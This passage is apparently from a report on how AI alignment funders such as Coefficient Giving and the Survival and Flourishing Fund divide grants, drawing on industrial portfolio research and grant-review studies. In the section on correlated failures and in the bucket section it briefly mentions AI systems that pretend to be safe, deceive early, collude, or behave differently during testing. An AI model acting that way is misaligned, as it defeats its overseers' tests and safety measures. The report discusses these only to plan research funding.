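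But a formula is sometimes easier to defend than judgement. In 1970 Dawes suggested that a University of Oregon committee use a point system to divide cuts in fellowships among departments. The committee refused, but it adopted such a system six months later, after realizing it could not justify the cuts by intuition. The points came from explicit measures of merit and need, so a department that lost money could see why.

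### Errors that the model adds

Poor forecasts, exaggeration and the optimizer's curse also affect unaided judgement. An optimizer adds errors when it treats estimates as exact. It will drop one project for another over a difference of 0.1, and it gives no weight to anything outside the model, such as a team's morale.

A more exact model also tends to use up the whole budget. If a portfolio's estimated costs add up to exactly the budget, and the estimates are right on average, the portfolio will overrun about half the time. In practice it will overrun more often, because selecting for value per dollar tends to favor projects whose costs have been underestimated. Choosing from a ranked list has the same bias but usually leaves a little money unspent.

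Unaided judgement is inconsistent, a fault that formulas avoid. Researchers have estimated how much weight a particular judge gives to each piece of information, then built a formula using those weights. Such formulas usually predict better than the judges they imitate. For the graduate students' grades, the average correlation rose from 0.33 for the judges to 0.50 for the formulas. Formulas using random weights with the correct signs scored 0.51, so the improvement seems to come from treating every case alike, not from the judges' choice of weights.

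### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler propose correcting the optimizer's curse by moving each estimate towards an average, with the least reliable estimates moving furthest. *The optimizer's curse (2026)*, a post on a statistics blog, describes a similar solution that its author had helped to develop separately. In the simplest version,

adjusted value = average + w × (estimate − average), where w = V ÷ (V + E).

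V is the variance of the projects' true values and E is the variance of the errors in the estimate.

In a hypothetical firm, projects are worth 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so V is 25. Project P is only a page of notes, and its estimate of 20 has an error of 10, so E is 100 and w is 0.2. Its adjusted value is 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 12. Project Q has a working prototype, and its estimate of 16 has an error of 2, so E is 4 and w is 25 ÷ 29, or about 0.86. Its adjusted value is about 15.2, so Q now ranks above P.

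If all the estimates are equally reliable, shrinking them doesn't change the projects' ranking, but it can still stop the firm from funding too many of them. In the earlier example with varied true values, a winning estimate of 20.9 shrinks to about 15.4, so the firm should reject that project if it costs 18.

*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, 2026) reports that a method of this kind reduced bias in simulations and at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. But the method is designed for settings that produce many estimates, and a firm with thirty projects has much less data for estimating V and E. In the stock market, several of DeMiguel and colleagues' 14 optimization models used shrinkage, and they did not consistently beat equal shares either.

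A firm can correct for optimism by looking at the results of similar past projects, a method called reference class forecasting. If comparable projects cost 30 percent more than planned on average, the firm adds 30 percent to the new estimate, whatever the team says. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, in *Reference class forecasting*, note that use of the method has grown, mostly for very large projects, but that questions remain about its validity and where it applies. The difficulty for R&D is deciding which past projects count as similar, especially when a project is meant to do something new.

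### Running the model many times

A firm can also give the optimizer a range for each estimate instead of a single number. A computer then solves the problem a thousand times with values drawn from those ranges. If a project appears in 950 of the resulting portfolios, the firm can fund it without much argument. If it appears in 500, the estimates are too uncertain to show whether it belongs, and managers can decide on other grounds. The ranges have to be honest, and if every forecast rests on the same optimistic assumption, the computer has to vary the forecasts together.

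Another approach is to choose a portfolio that does reasonably well even if the estimates are somewhat wrong. DeMiguel and colleagues tested one such "robust" method, which two of them had helped to invent, and it didn't outperform equal shares.

The model may be most useful for finding out which estimates deserve more work. In the three-project example at the start of the report, the best choice was B and C, which were worth 17.5 together, while A was worth 12. The combined value of B and C would have to fall by almost a third before A was worth more, so refining their sales forecasts is probably a waste of time. But B and C use the whole budget. If B costs 5.5 instead of 5, the firm can't afford both, and its best portfolio is A alone. Managers should therefore check the costs of B and C before their sales forecasts.

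## How do alignment funders divide their money now?

In most alignment funding, one grantmaker investigates one proposal and persuades a colleague to approve it. Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder, works this way. The main exception is the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Its evaluators state how quickly the value of extra money falls as each applicant receives more, and software uses their answers to allocate grants. This process is closer to an optimization model than anything Cooper and colleagues found at leading firms in 1997, but it allocates only about 2 percent of alignment money.

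### The size of the field

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organizations) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

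Other figures for 2025 differ because they cover different work. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $157 million for the technical safety team alone, up from $46 million in 2024. An outside tally of grants from two of Coefficient's funds comes to about $400 million. Those funds probably include work that the $351 million figure excludes, such as policy, and the tally omits any unpublished grants.

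The table gives rough estimates for the larger funders, in millions of dollars. The estimates come from public information as of mid-2026, and some are extrapolations. For example, Longview's 2026 figure is twice what it moved in the first half of the year.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff working on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 351–400 | Over 1,000 | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises donors | 60 | 350 | 13 |
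| OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 | 2 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 20–40 | 8 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 2 |

Some of this money may be counted twice, because funders give to one another's programs, and some of it goes to causes other than AI safety. Funders also commit money before they spend it. Coefficient's grantmakers recently recommended giving Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million over three years, or about $23 million a year.

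### From proposal to renewal at Coefficient

A grant from Coefficient goes through roughly five steps:

1. Finding the project. In early 2025 the technical safety team concluded that research was short of money and people, and no longer short of promising approaches. It published a call for proposals on several research directions, which helped it make more than 200 grants that year. Staff also search directly. If they think an organization should exist and doesn't, they plan it and look for a founder.
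2. Investigating it. A grantmaker judges whether the work matters and whether these people can do it, partly by asking others who have worked with them. The grantmaker can also change the project, for instance by suggesting a larger budget, or by making the second half of the money depend on a milestone.
3. Making the case. The grantmaker writes a recommendation for someone who knows the area less well.
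4. Approving it. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after their first conversation.
5. Renewing it. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training program for alignment researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows, and cohorts now have around a hundred.

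Coefficient has traditionally tried to equalize marginal returns, so that another dollar does about as much good in one of its funds as in any other. A firm that ranks projects by value per dollar does much the same thing, but usually starts from a fixed budget. Coefficient's AI total seems to depend more on what its staff find to fund. In March 2026 its chief executive warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but by the end of August it was on course to triple.

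Coefficient can let the total grow because it mostly judges each grant by whether it is good enough to clear a "bar". This is close to the threshold rule in Keisler's simulations. Coefficient still has to compare funds in some budget decisions, where more money for one means less for another. But the March letter argued for paying less attention to such comparisons, because many of the best grants had been far above the bar and the hard part had been recruiting a founder to fund.

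### Looser versions of industrial tools

A call for proposals in one research area looks like a strategic bucket, except that the funder does not have to set the amount in advance. The technical safety team's giving more than tripled in the year of its call. A firm closes a bucket when the money runs out, but Coefficient closed a call for AI governance proposals partly to give staff more time to create new organizations.

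Grantmakers also ask much the same questions about every proposal, as firms that use scoring models do. But in Coefficient's descriptions of its process, nobody adds up ratings with fixed weights. One grantmaker can recommend a project mainly because of its founder, and another can reject a good idea because the team is weak, without having to assign a numerical weight to either factor.

Milestones and renewals partly serve as gates, as with MATS. But while a firm that stops a project can move its chemists to other projects, a funder that refuses a renewal keeps its money and can't reassign the grantee's staff. The grantee is a separate organization and may continue with another funder's money.

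### How the S-process works

*Considerations against s-process philanthropy* contrasts two ways for a donor to give. The donor can pick a foundation and defer to it on the details, or can pick several evaluators, ask each what they would do with every possible budget, and have them compete for the money. SFF takes the second approach, mainly for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The "s" in "s-process" stands for simulation, because the software lets Tallinn and the evaluators, called recommenders, try out many ways of dividing the money before choosing one.

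Each recommender draws a curve for every application they want to fund, showing how much good another dollar would do at each level of funding. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), an algorithm then allocates a little of the first recommender's money where that recommender values it most, then a little of the second's, and so on, cycling through the recommenders until the money is gone.

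Suppose Ana has $600,000 to allocate. She values the first dollar to project X at 10 and thinks the value of each further dollar falls steadily, reaching zero at $1 million. For project Y, the value starts at 6 and falls steadily to zero at $600,000. If Ana were the only recommender, she would allocate the first $400,000 to X. Another dollar to X would then be worth 6 to her, the same as the first dollar to Y. She would split the remaining $200,000 equally, so X would get $500,000 and Y $100,000.

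A second person, Ben, has $400,000. He thinks X is worthless and values the first dollar to Y at 10, with the value of each further dollar falling steadily to zero at $1 million. The software alternates between Ana and Ben until each has spent $400,000, hers on X and his on Y. Another dollar to X is then worth 6 to Ana, but another dollar to Y is worth only 2 to her because Ben has already funded it. Her last $200,000 therefore goes to X, and the final grants are $600,000 for X and $400,000 for Y.

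Project Y gets its money because one person is keen on it, and Ana's lukewarm opinion doesn't reduce the grant. A committee that voted might have funded only projects they both liked.

For a single recommender, this procedure of giving each dollar to its best current use produces the highest total value according to that person's curves, because grants can be almost any size and each curve slopes downward. It mostly avoids the leftover-money problem that made ranking fail for firms with all-or-nothing projects. With several recommenders, the software doesn't maximize any common total, because Ana's 6 and Ben's 6 may not mean the same thing.

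Tallinn draws curves too, but his are for the recommenders. They show how valuable he thinks it is to let Ana direct another dollar, compared with letting Ben direct it. He can also adjust the final grants himself.

Each curve describes a single applicant, so Ana cannot directly express that two projects are worth little unless both get funded, or that a second group working on the same question would add nothing. She has to notice these cases and change her curves by hand.

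### The 2025 round

Twelve recommenders took part in 2025, divided into three tracks. The Freedom Track looked for work that prevents concentrations of authority, and the Fairness Track looked for uses of AI that empower the disempowered. A simulated thirteenth recommender, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, averaged everyone's curves. The figures below, in millions of dollars, are from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

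| Source of recommendation | Estimate before the round | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track (6 recommenders) | 6–12 | 14.97 |
| Freedom Track (3) | 2–4 | 13.99 |
| Fairness Track (3) | 2–4 | 1.80 |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | None given | 3.58 |

The total was $34.33 million, against an estimate of $10 million to $20 million. The Freedom Track exceeded its own estimate by too much to be comparable to a strategic bucket in a firm. Its money also went to other themes, because recommenders often chose applications from outside their own track. Across all the tracks, applications aimed only at freedom got $1.11 million. Applicants to a track can therefore count on the attention of certain evaluators more than on a particular sum.

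A few people can account for most of a grant. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research group, was recommended for $1.607 million, with 97 percent coming from the three Freedom Track recommenders and nothing from the average recommender. FAR AI, another research group, got $919,000, almost three-quarters of it from the average recommender, which suggests that many people thought fairly well of it.

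Most of the first group's money was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. These pledges made up about $9.7 million of the round. The algorithm boosted applicants who accepted them by counting the outside money they would attract. SFF later published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), a list of grants that other donors could make beyond what Tallinn had funded.

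### The rules for 2026

For 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million. It planned to give $10 million to $20 million to the Main Track, and $2 million to $4 million each to the Freedom Track, the Fairness Track and three new rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. The new rounds were to have their own recommenders.

An application normally needs a quick grant to enter the main round. Trusted people called speculators make these grants on their own judgement. Recommenders can add an application directly, but rarely do. The main round closed on April 22, with recommendations due in September, so the quick grants also help projects that can't wait five months.

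### Criticism from the recommenders

The most detailed evaluation is *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), by one of that year's recommenders. The writer likes the basic idea of competing recommenders and thinks SFF is much better than nothing, but guesses that its grants achieve only somewhat more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. This is one person's impression, formed before Tallinn had chosen the 2026 grants.

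Lack of time was a large part of the trouble. SFF told recommenders to expect about 30 hours of work. One task was to glance at 150 to 200 applications in an hour, or 18 to 24 seconds each, and rate from 0 to 4 how much each deserved investigation. The critic read none of the applications in full.

The curves also caused problems. One experienced recommender's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. After the critic objected, this recommender raised the limit for some applicants. A recommender, possibly the same one, replied that the figure made more sense in context but endorsed the criticism as a whole. The software uses these limits to divide millions of dollars, and it has no way to detect one that was set carelessly.

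The head of the company that runs the process corrected several points. Recommenders had to skim about 200 proposals, up from about 120 the year before, but had to form opinions on only 50, and they divided the deeper work among themselves. Speculators had approved over $8 million in quick grants in April and May. These corrections address some of the complaints about speed and organization, but forming 50 opinions in 30 hours still allows an average of only 36 minutes per proposal, and any meetings would reduce that.

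Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, reports similar strain after serving as a recommender for the fourth time. He has spent up to several times the expected 30 hours, and thought the process was "clearly breaking down" under more than 200 applications, though his overall opinion of it is still positive. The informal *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* also praises SFF's choices. All of these are judgements about which grants looked good, and none compares what S-process grants achieved with what a foundation's grants achieved.

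A foundation has one clear advantage, which is that its staff can follow a grantee over time. At Coefficient, the person who handles a renewal can know what happened to the last grant. SFF's recommenders change from round to round, and nobody is responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next.

### A version for many donors

In July 2026 Oliver Habryka, who had helped build SFF's software, opened the S-process to other donors. He expects a first round of $15 million to $25 million, with recommendations due around October 23, and another round every three months (Habryka 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). Evaluators may ignore applications outside their field. They receive 2 percent of the money they direct, and the platform charges another 3 percent.

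Donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one donor has $10 million and wants a project to receive up to $100,000 in total, while another has $5 million and wants it to receive up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000 alone, for a total of about $83,300.

A donor could still pretend not to care about a popular project, let others pay for it, and keep more money for personal favourites. According to Mowshowitz, Habryka answers that honest donors will do well enough and that any gaming would be visible. That seems reasonable for a small group whose members expect to meet again, but less so if hundreds of strangers join. Mowshowitz is also an evaluator on the platform and stands to earn its fee.

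### AI tools

Funders use AI to help prepare grant decisions, but none of those described here reports letting AI make them. Coefficient Giving has begun to share instructions that help the AI model Claude draft grant write-ups and calculate cost-effectiveness, and says this work is at an early stage. In SFF's 2026 round, recommenders often worked from AI summaries of long applications. Mowshowitz found the AI tools very helpful. *SFF is very suboptimal* expresses a preference for applications short enough to read.

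Coefficient's cost-effectiveness calculations are its closest equivalent to a firm's financial estimates. They help it judge one grant at a time, and it describes no program for choosing the whole set of grants.

### Is the limit time or money?

Coefficient Giving says that staff time is "the main thing preventing us from scaling our impact." A former grantmaker there quickly estimated in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate AI safety grants full time. Dividing the 2026 totals in the first table by that number gives roughly $30 million to $60 million per person. Current Coefficient staff say that when they fail to fill a post, the money usually sits in an account for another year. Most of these claims come from people trying to recruit grantmakers, who have a reason to stress the shortage.

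One SFF recommender disputed the argument, saying he could immediately name five established organizations that could each use another $10 million. He asked why Coefficient needs so many specialists if part-time recommenders can move millions after a month or two of work. A Coefficient manager replied that such organizations may be looking for other donors to avoid depending on one, or may have uses for the money that fall below Coefficient's bar. The manager also said that most of the new staff's time would go into strategy and finding founders, which takes far longer than answering applications.

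Money is a limit at SFF. Mowshowitz would have been happy to see his 2026 choices get "vastly more money" than the round had, although he was also short of time. Both funders can be right because their money isn't interchangeable. According to the *Opinionated Review*, Coefficient's main donor doesn't want to support some kinds of work that Coefficient's grantmakers might choose. Those projects have to look elsewhere, however much money Coefficient has.

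Coefficient's growth also suggests that a shortage of staff limits the number of grants more than the total amount given. Most of its grants over $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026. The largest for AI safety, $160 million for a new alignment research organization called Resolution, is more than its technical safety team gave in 2025 across more than 200 grants.

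## Which findings from industry carry over to alignment grantmaking?

Industry's record gives alignment funders good reason to distrust precise estimates of a project's value, since firms' estimates were poor and alignment funders' are probably worse. But it doesn't show that funders should avoid formal models. Several alignment approaches may fail for the same reason, and a funder who scores each grant separately can easily miss this. The industrial tools most worth borrowing are therefore simple ones that cover the whole set of grants, with an optimizer used only to check how much the choice of grants depends on the estimates.

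### Were firms right not to optimize?

Firms do not optimize, but this is a reason for alignment funders not to optimize only if firms were right not to and their reasons also apply to funders.

Competition gives some reason to think firms were right not to rely on optimizers. If an optimizer had picked much better projects, the firms using it should have earned more, and their rivals should have copied them. But research takes years to pay off, and luck affects the results so much that rivals might not have noticed the advantage. Firms also relied heavily on financial rankings, which the surveys associated with the worst-rated portfolios. Treating firms' habits as good advice would mean recommending those rankings too.

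Firms may have had several reasons for not optimizing, and these apply to alignment funders to different degrees:

- Poor data: Firms could not forecast costs, sales or chances of success well. Alignment funders have the same problem, probably in a worse form.
- Office politics: A research manager has to cut the projects of colleagues down the corridor. A funder's applicants mostly work elsewhere, so refusing them is easier, although people in a small field may still know one another.
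- Habit and lack of knowledge: Some Canadian firms had never learned the techniques. This hardly applies to a field where one funder already allocates grants with software.
- Slow computers: This no longer matters for a list of a few hundred grants.

Only the finding that data is poor clearly carries over to alignment grantmaking. A funder can check the quality of its own estimates, and will learn more from that about whether to optimize its portfolio than from the choices chemical companies made in 1997.

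### No sales to check the forecasts

A firm eventually finds out whether a product sold. An alignment funder usually wants to make some future harm less likely, and if the harm never happens, nobody can tell whether a particular grant helped. The funder can check whether a team finished its work, whether other researchers used it, and whether an AI company adopted it, but it can't easily tell whether the adoption made anyone safer.

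A funder without results can't fit the weights in a scoring formula or measure how far to shrink its estimates, which weakens the case for formal models. But grantmakers who rely on instinct don't get results to learn from either. The lack of feedback is a reason to trust every method less, and it counts against formal models mainly if people trust a model's output more than they would trust a colleague's opinion.

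Alignment funders seek a public benefit, so they can count the value of a discovery whoever uses it, while a firm gains little from one that only its rivals can use. A funder may also have less reason than a firm does to dislike risk for its own sake. If it wants the field to find at least one method that works, its goal is closer to Rao's 1969 objective, maximizing the chance of at least one success, than to mean-variance optimization.

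The best way to divide a budget also depends on what other funders spend. Suppose two research areas are equally important, and the benefit of each grows with the logarithm of everything spent on it. Other funders already spend $30 million on one area and $10 million on the other, and a new funder has $20 million. If it splits its money equally, the totals become $40 million and $20 million. If it gives everything to the neglected area, both totals are $30 million, and the combined benefit is greater. The equal split does only as much good as losing about $3.3 million of the new funder's money and giving the rest to the neglected area.

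That calculation is easy, which favours using a model, but it assumes that the other funders don't respond. If they see the new money and move their own out of the neglected area, some of the benefit disappears. A funder as large as Coefficient Giving has to account for this, though a small one can probably ignore it.

### Safety methods that fail together

Correlation between projects mostly makes a firm's profits more variable, but in alignment it can determine whether anything works at all. Dung and Mai (2025) give two extreme cases in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten safety techniques each fail with probability 0.1 and the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, that probability is 0.1, the same as for a single technique, so the other nine add no protection.

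In an intermediate case, suppose there is a 5 percent chance that one common cause, such as AI systems that pretend to be safe, makes every technique of the usual kind fail. Each of these techniques has a 10 percent chance of failing, including from the common cause, and failures from other causes are independent. Two such techniques would both fail about 5.3 percent of the time, and adding a third would lower the chance that all of them fail only to 5.0 percent. Adding instead a different technique that fails 40 percent of the time, for unrelated reasons, would lower it to 2.1 percent, even though a funder who scored techniques one at a time would rank that technique last.

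The less reliable technique is the better addition whenever the common cause is more than about 0.5 percent likely, so the funder needs only a rough estimate of the 5 percent figure.

Dung and Mai also ask whether each of seven existing or proposed alignment techniques would withstand seven conditions. The table shows five of the techniques. "High cost" means developers may refuse to use a technique because it is expensive or makes their systems less capable. "Bad generalization" means a system behaves well in training but not in new situations.

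| Technique | Conditions it withstands | Conditions that defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Representation engineering: adjusting patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty | 5 | Early deception, bad generalization |
| Iterated amplification: a person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains them on the combined work | 5 | High cost, bad generalization |
| Scientist AI: a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 4 (2 unclear) | High cost |
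| Training on human ratings | 2 | Five, including early deception |
| Debate: two AIs argue before a human judge | 1 (1 unclear) | Five, including collusion between AIs |

A funder who ranked the techniques by the middle column would pick representation engineering and iterated amplification, but bad generalization defeats both. An optimizer that minimized shared weaknesses would instead pick representation engineering and Scientist AI, because no single condition in the table clearly defeats both.

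That answer depends on the table's accuracy, and Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory. Their text suggests that iterated amplification may be vulnerable to deception and collusion, although their table lists it as vulnerable to neither. They also leave out monitoring and safety evaluations, which may fail for different reasons. Even if the table is accurate, two of its failure conditions can occur together. If developers refuse to pay for Scientist AI, only representation engineering remains, and it fails if deception emerges early.

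Their broader conclusion is more secure. The inexpensive techniques closest to current practice, including training on human ratings and training on AI ratings, share almost all their weaknesses because they all belong to the same standard training process. A funder doesn't need an exact correlation for every pair of grants to look for research that avoids those weaknesses.

### How quickly do returns fall?

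A model also needs an assumption about how much good extra money does as an area grows. Suppose a funder gives research areas A and B weights of 0.020 and 0.019, but B's true weight is 0.038, twice the funder's estimate.

If returns are proportional to spending, an area's value is its weight times the money spent on it. The optimizer gives everything to A because 0.020 is slightly more than 0.019. Each unit of money produces 0.020 instead of the 0.038 it would have produced in B, so the funder loses about 47 percent of the attainable value.

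Now suppose an area's value is its weight times the logarithm of spending, so that every doubling of its budget adds the same amount. The next dollar adds the area's weight divided by the money already spent there. The best split makes this equal for both areas, so each area's share is proportional to its weight. The funder gives 51.3 percent to A and 48.7 percent to B, when the best split would have been 34.5 and 65.5 percent. The lost value is

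0.020 × ln(34.5 ÷ 51.3) + 0.038 × ln(65.5 ÷ 48.7) ≈ 0.0033.

Dividing this by the total weight of 0.058 gives 0.057, which is equivalent to losing about 6 percent of the budget and dividing the rest perfectly (1 − e^−0.057 ≈ 0.06). The table also includes an exactly even split, which needs no weights.

| Division of money | Loss if returns are proportional | Loss if returns are logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
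| Everything to A | 47% of the value | Unlimited, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity |
| 51.3% to A, 48.7% to B | 24% of the value | As bad as losing 6% of the budget |
| Half to each | 24% of the value | As bad as losing 5% of the budget |

The funder makes the same mistake about B under both assumptions about returns, but the mistake does much more harm under one of them. The shape of the returns therefore matters more than whether A's weight is 0.020 or 0.021. The optimizer's split also does slightly worse than an even one, because its estimates favour the wrong area.

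Neither shape is quite realistic. An area that gets nothing from this funder usually gets something from others, so the unlimited loss is an artefact of the formula. Some work also achieves little until it has a large budget. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), a survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found eight research areas that experts considered highly important but did not expect $10 million over two years to advance much. They included protecting the supply chain for AI systems and understanding how models reason internally. If two such areas each need $30 million to produce anything, a funder that splits $40 million evenly between them gets nothing.

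SmithKline Beecham's practice of asking each team for several plans could help alignment funders. A funder that asks what a group would do with half its budget, and with twice its budget, learns something about how the group's returns change with funding. Coefficient Giving already encourages its strongest grantees to plan for larger budgets, and its grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. Asking for a smaller plan as well would help show what the last part of a grant adds.

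The article *funding decision making systems* describes a similar alternative to all-or-nothing funding. Each applicant would get a share of the money it requested, depending on its ratings. This limits the damage when a rating is wrong, but it would suit a team that needs a whole computing cluster less well than a laboratory that can hire one fewer researcher.

### How far do grant reviewers agree?

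Scoring models and optimizers both depend on people's ratings of proposals. There is little evidence about ratings of alignment grants, but researchers have studied ratings of ordinary science grants for decades. They often report reliability, the share (from 0 to 1) of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications.

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the funders. Averaging the three to five reviews that an application typically received raised reliability to between 0.50 and 0.65. At a reliability of 0.50, an application that scores two points above average would probably score only about one point above average with a much larger panel. One funder would have needed 14 reviewers per application to reach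 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

Replacing unusually harsh or generous reviewers would not have reduced disagreement much, because stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3.1 percent of the variation in disagreement. Reviewers chosen for their subject expertise disagreed about 15 percent more than ordinary panel members, so an alignment funder can't assume specialists will agree. Some disagreement is useful, though, because one expert may see a flaw that another missed.

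Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01*, found even less agreement among 412 scientists who reviewed 48 grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). With three reviewers, the overall rating had a reliability of only 0.2. Reaching 0.5 would have taken 12 reviewers for the overall rating and at least 17 for the rating of a proposal's significance. Reviewers agreed most about the investigator, perhaps because they could count past papers and grants. This is a bad sign for alignment funders, who care a lot about a problem's importance and often back people with few past papers or grants.

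But the NIH eventually funded all 48 of those projects, half of them after revisions, so the sample excluded the worst proposals. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, explain why this lowers measured reliability. Suppose the true quality of all applications has a variance of 4 and reviewers' errors have a variance of 6. Reliability is 4 ÷ (4 + 6) = 0.4. If researchers study only the good applications, the variance in quality might be 0.5, and reliability falls to 0.5 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.08, although the reviewers are just as accurate. When Erosheva and colleagues used the full range of applications to two American organizations, their reliability estimates were above 0.6. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* also reports high agreement in a European Union grant programme.

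The difficulty for a funder is choosing among the good applications. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund an application 81 to 82 percent of the time for poorer applications, but only 33 to 35 percent for the top ones. Part of this gap arises because the scores that counted as fundable covered a much narrower range. Even so, panels are probably better at rejecting weak proposals than at ranking strong ones.

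Even a good AI reviewer may often disagree with human reviewers. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) notes that correlations between reviewers often fall between 0.2 and 0.4, which limits how well any outside system can match them. If a single review has a reliability of 0.25, even a perfect judge of quality would have a correlation of only about 0.5 with it. A funder therefore shouldn't reject an AI tool just because it often disagrees with individual reviewers, but agreement with them wouldn't prove that the tool is good either.

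### Do better scores go with better research?

Reviewers could agree with one another and still be wrong about which research will succeed. An analysis of more than 130,000 NIH grants found that projects with better scores produced more publications and citations. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants that had scored in the top 20 percent, the range where most funding decisions are now made. Among these grants, scores accounted for only about 1 percent of the variance in citations. When a grant with above-median citations was compared with one below the median, the more-cited grant had the better score about 54 percent of the time.

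Even a weak correlation between scores and citations can matter when a funder makes many grants. Each percentile point of improvement in a grant's score was associated with 9.6 more citations, so a ten-point improvement was associated with about 96 more, compared with a median of about 128 citations per grant. If the relationship were causal and citations had some value, ignoring the scores would be wasteful. Some of the difference may come from timing, though, because more recent grants tended to have better scores and citations per paper had risen over the years.

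Other evidence is mixed. *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* (Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014) found a moderate correlation between peer review scores and citations for 227 funded projects. *Factors influencing the scientific performance of Momentum grant holders* found a correlation close to zero between scores and later publications.

All these studies covered only funded projects, so they can't show how the rejected ones would have done. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, add that the few funded applications with worse scores were not typical of applications with such scores. NIH institutes also negotiated changes to fix problems reviewers had found, so the research was sometimes better than the proposal reviewers had scored. Both facts could make reviewers seem less skilled than they were.

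Citations are also a doubtful measure of success for alignment. A widely cited paper may make AI systems more useful without making them safer, and an important security measure may produce no paper. The NIH results suggest that alignment funders should use scores to remove weak applications but should ignore small differences near the top. Fang and colleagues propose choosing among the top 20 percent of applications at random or according to the funder's priorities. For alignment, choosing by priorities seems better than a lottery, because the funder can favour approaches unlike those it already supports.

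Averaging reviewers' scores may work against unconventional proposals. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues had 142 medical researchers evaluate 150 proposals. A proposal that was one standard deviation more novel had an expected rank 4.5 percentile points lower. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader similarly note in *Choose Your Moments* (2023) that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. A proposal may be valuable because its assumptions differ from the rest of the field's, yet reviewers from the field may mark it down. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's process partly avoids this, because one enthusiastic recommender can fund a project that the others dislike.

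### Buckets based on what could go wrong

Strategic buckets carry over fairly well. They help when a firm can't compare different types of project reliably, and an alignment funder has the same difficulty comparing, say, a test for today's models with a theory about much more capable ones. Firms that used buckets also tended to have better-rated portfolios, although that is partly true by definition.

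An alignment funder could base its buckets on the assumptions that projects share. One bucket might hold research that works only if people can judge an AI's answers, and another might hold research that could still help if they can't. Without buckets, similar projects may get most of the money. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, six of the ten most promising areas concerned tests of dangerous capabilities. Those tests could all mislead if models learn to behave differently during testing.

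Coefficient Giving organizes its staff in a similar way. Most of its AI teams cover particular themes and hedge across different possible arrival dates for very powerful AI, while a newer team plans for the possibility that it arrives within a few years. This guarantees each possibility some attention, but not a fixed amount of money.

A funder should count other funders' spending when it sets its buckets, and shouldn't create so many that each is too small to pay for a serious attempt. Like a firm, it can leave a bucket partly unspent when good proposals run out.

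### Scores per hour of staff time

Firms got better rankings when they divided a project's value by the resource they were short of. At Coefficient Giving, that resource is mainly staff time. Suppose one grant would do 30 units of good and take 60 hours to investigate, while another would do 12 units and take 15 hours. If the grants are the same size, the first does more good per dollar, but the second does more per hour (0.8 units against 0.5). A team short of time but not money should investigate the second first.

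The grantmaker has to guess these figures before spending the hours, so this ratio is most useful for deciding which applications to open. It also favours large grants, because a grant ten times as big rarely takes ten times as long to investigate. Favouring large grants is sensible only while money is plentiful. When money and time are both short, relying on a single ratio can lead to bad choices, as it did for the firm that ran out of staff and left most of its capital unspent.

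O'Brien and colleagues' survey shows that a single rating can change how research areas rank. They asked experts to rate areas from 1 to 5 for importance and for tractability, meaning how much $10 million would achieve, then multiplied the two averages. The top area, on how abilities emerge as models grow, scored 5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25, but only three people had rated its importance and four its tractability. If one of those four had rated its tractability one point lower, the area would have scored 20.00 and dropped to third.

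The sample may also favour some areas. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written important papers in those areas, and 53 completed at least one assessment. They were encouraged to rate only the areas they knew, which makes the ratings better informed but also lets people judge the importance of their own field. The ranking is useful for finding areas to investigate, but it would be a poor basis for dividing a budget.

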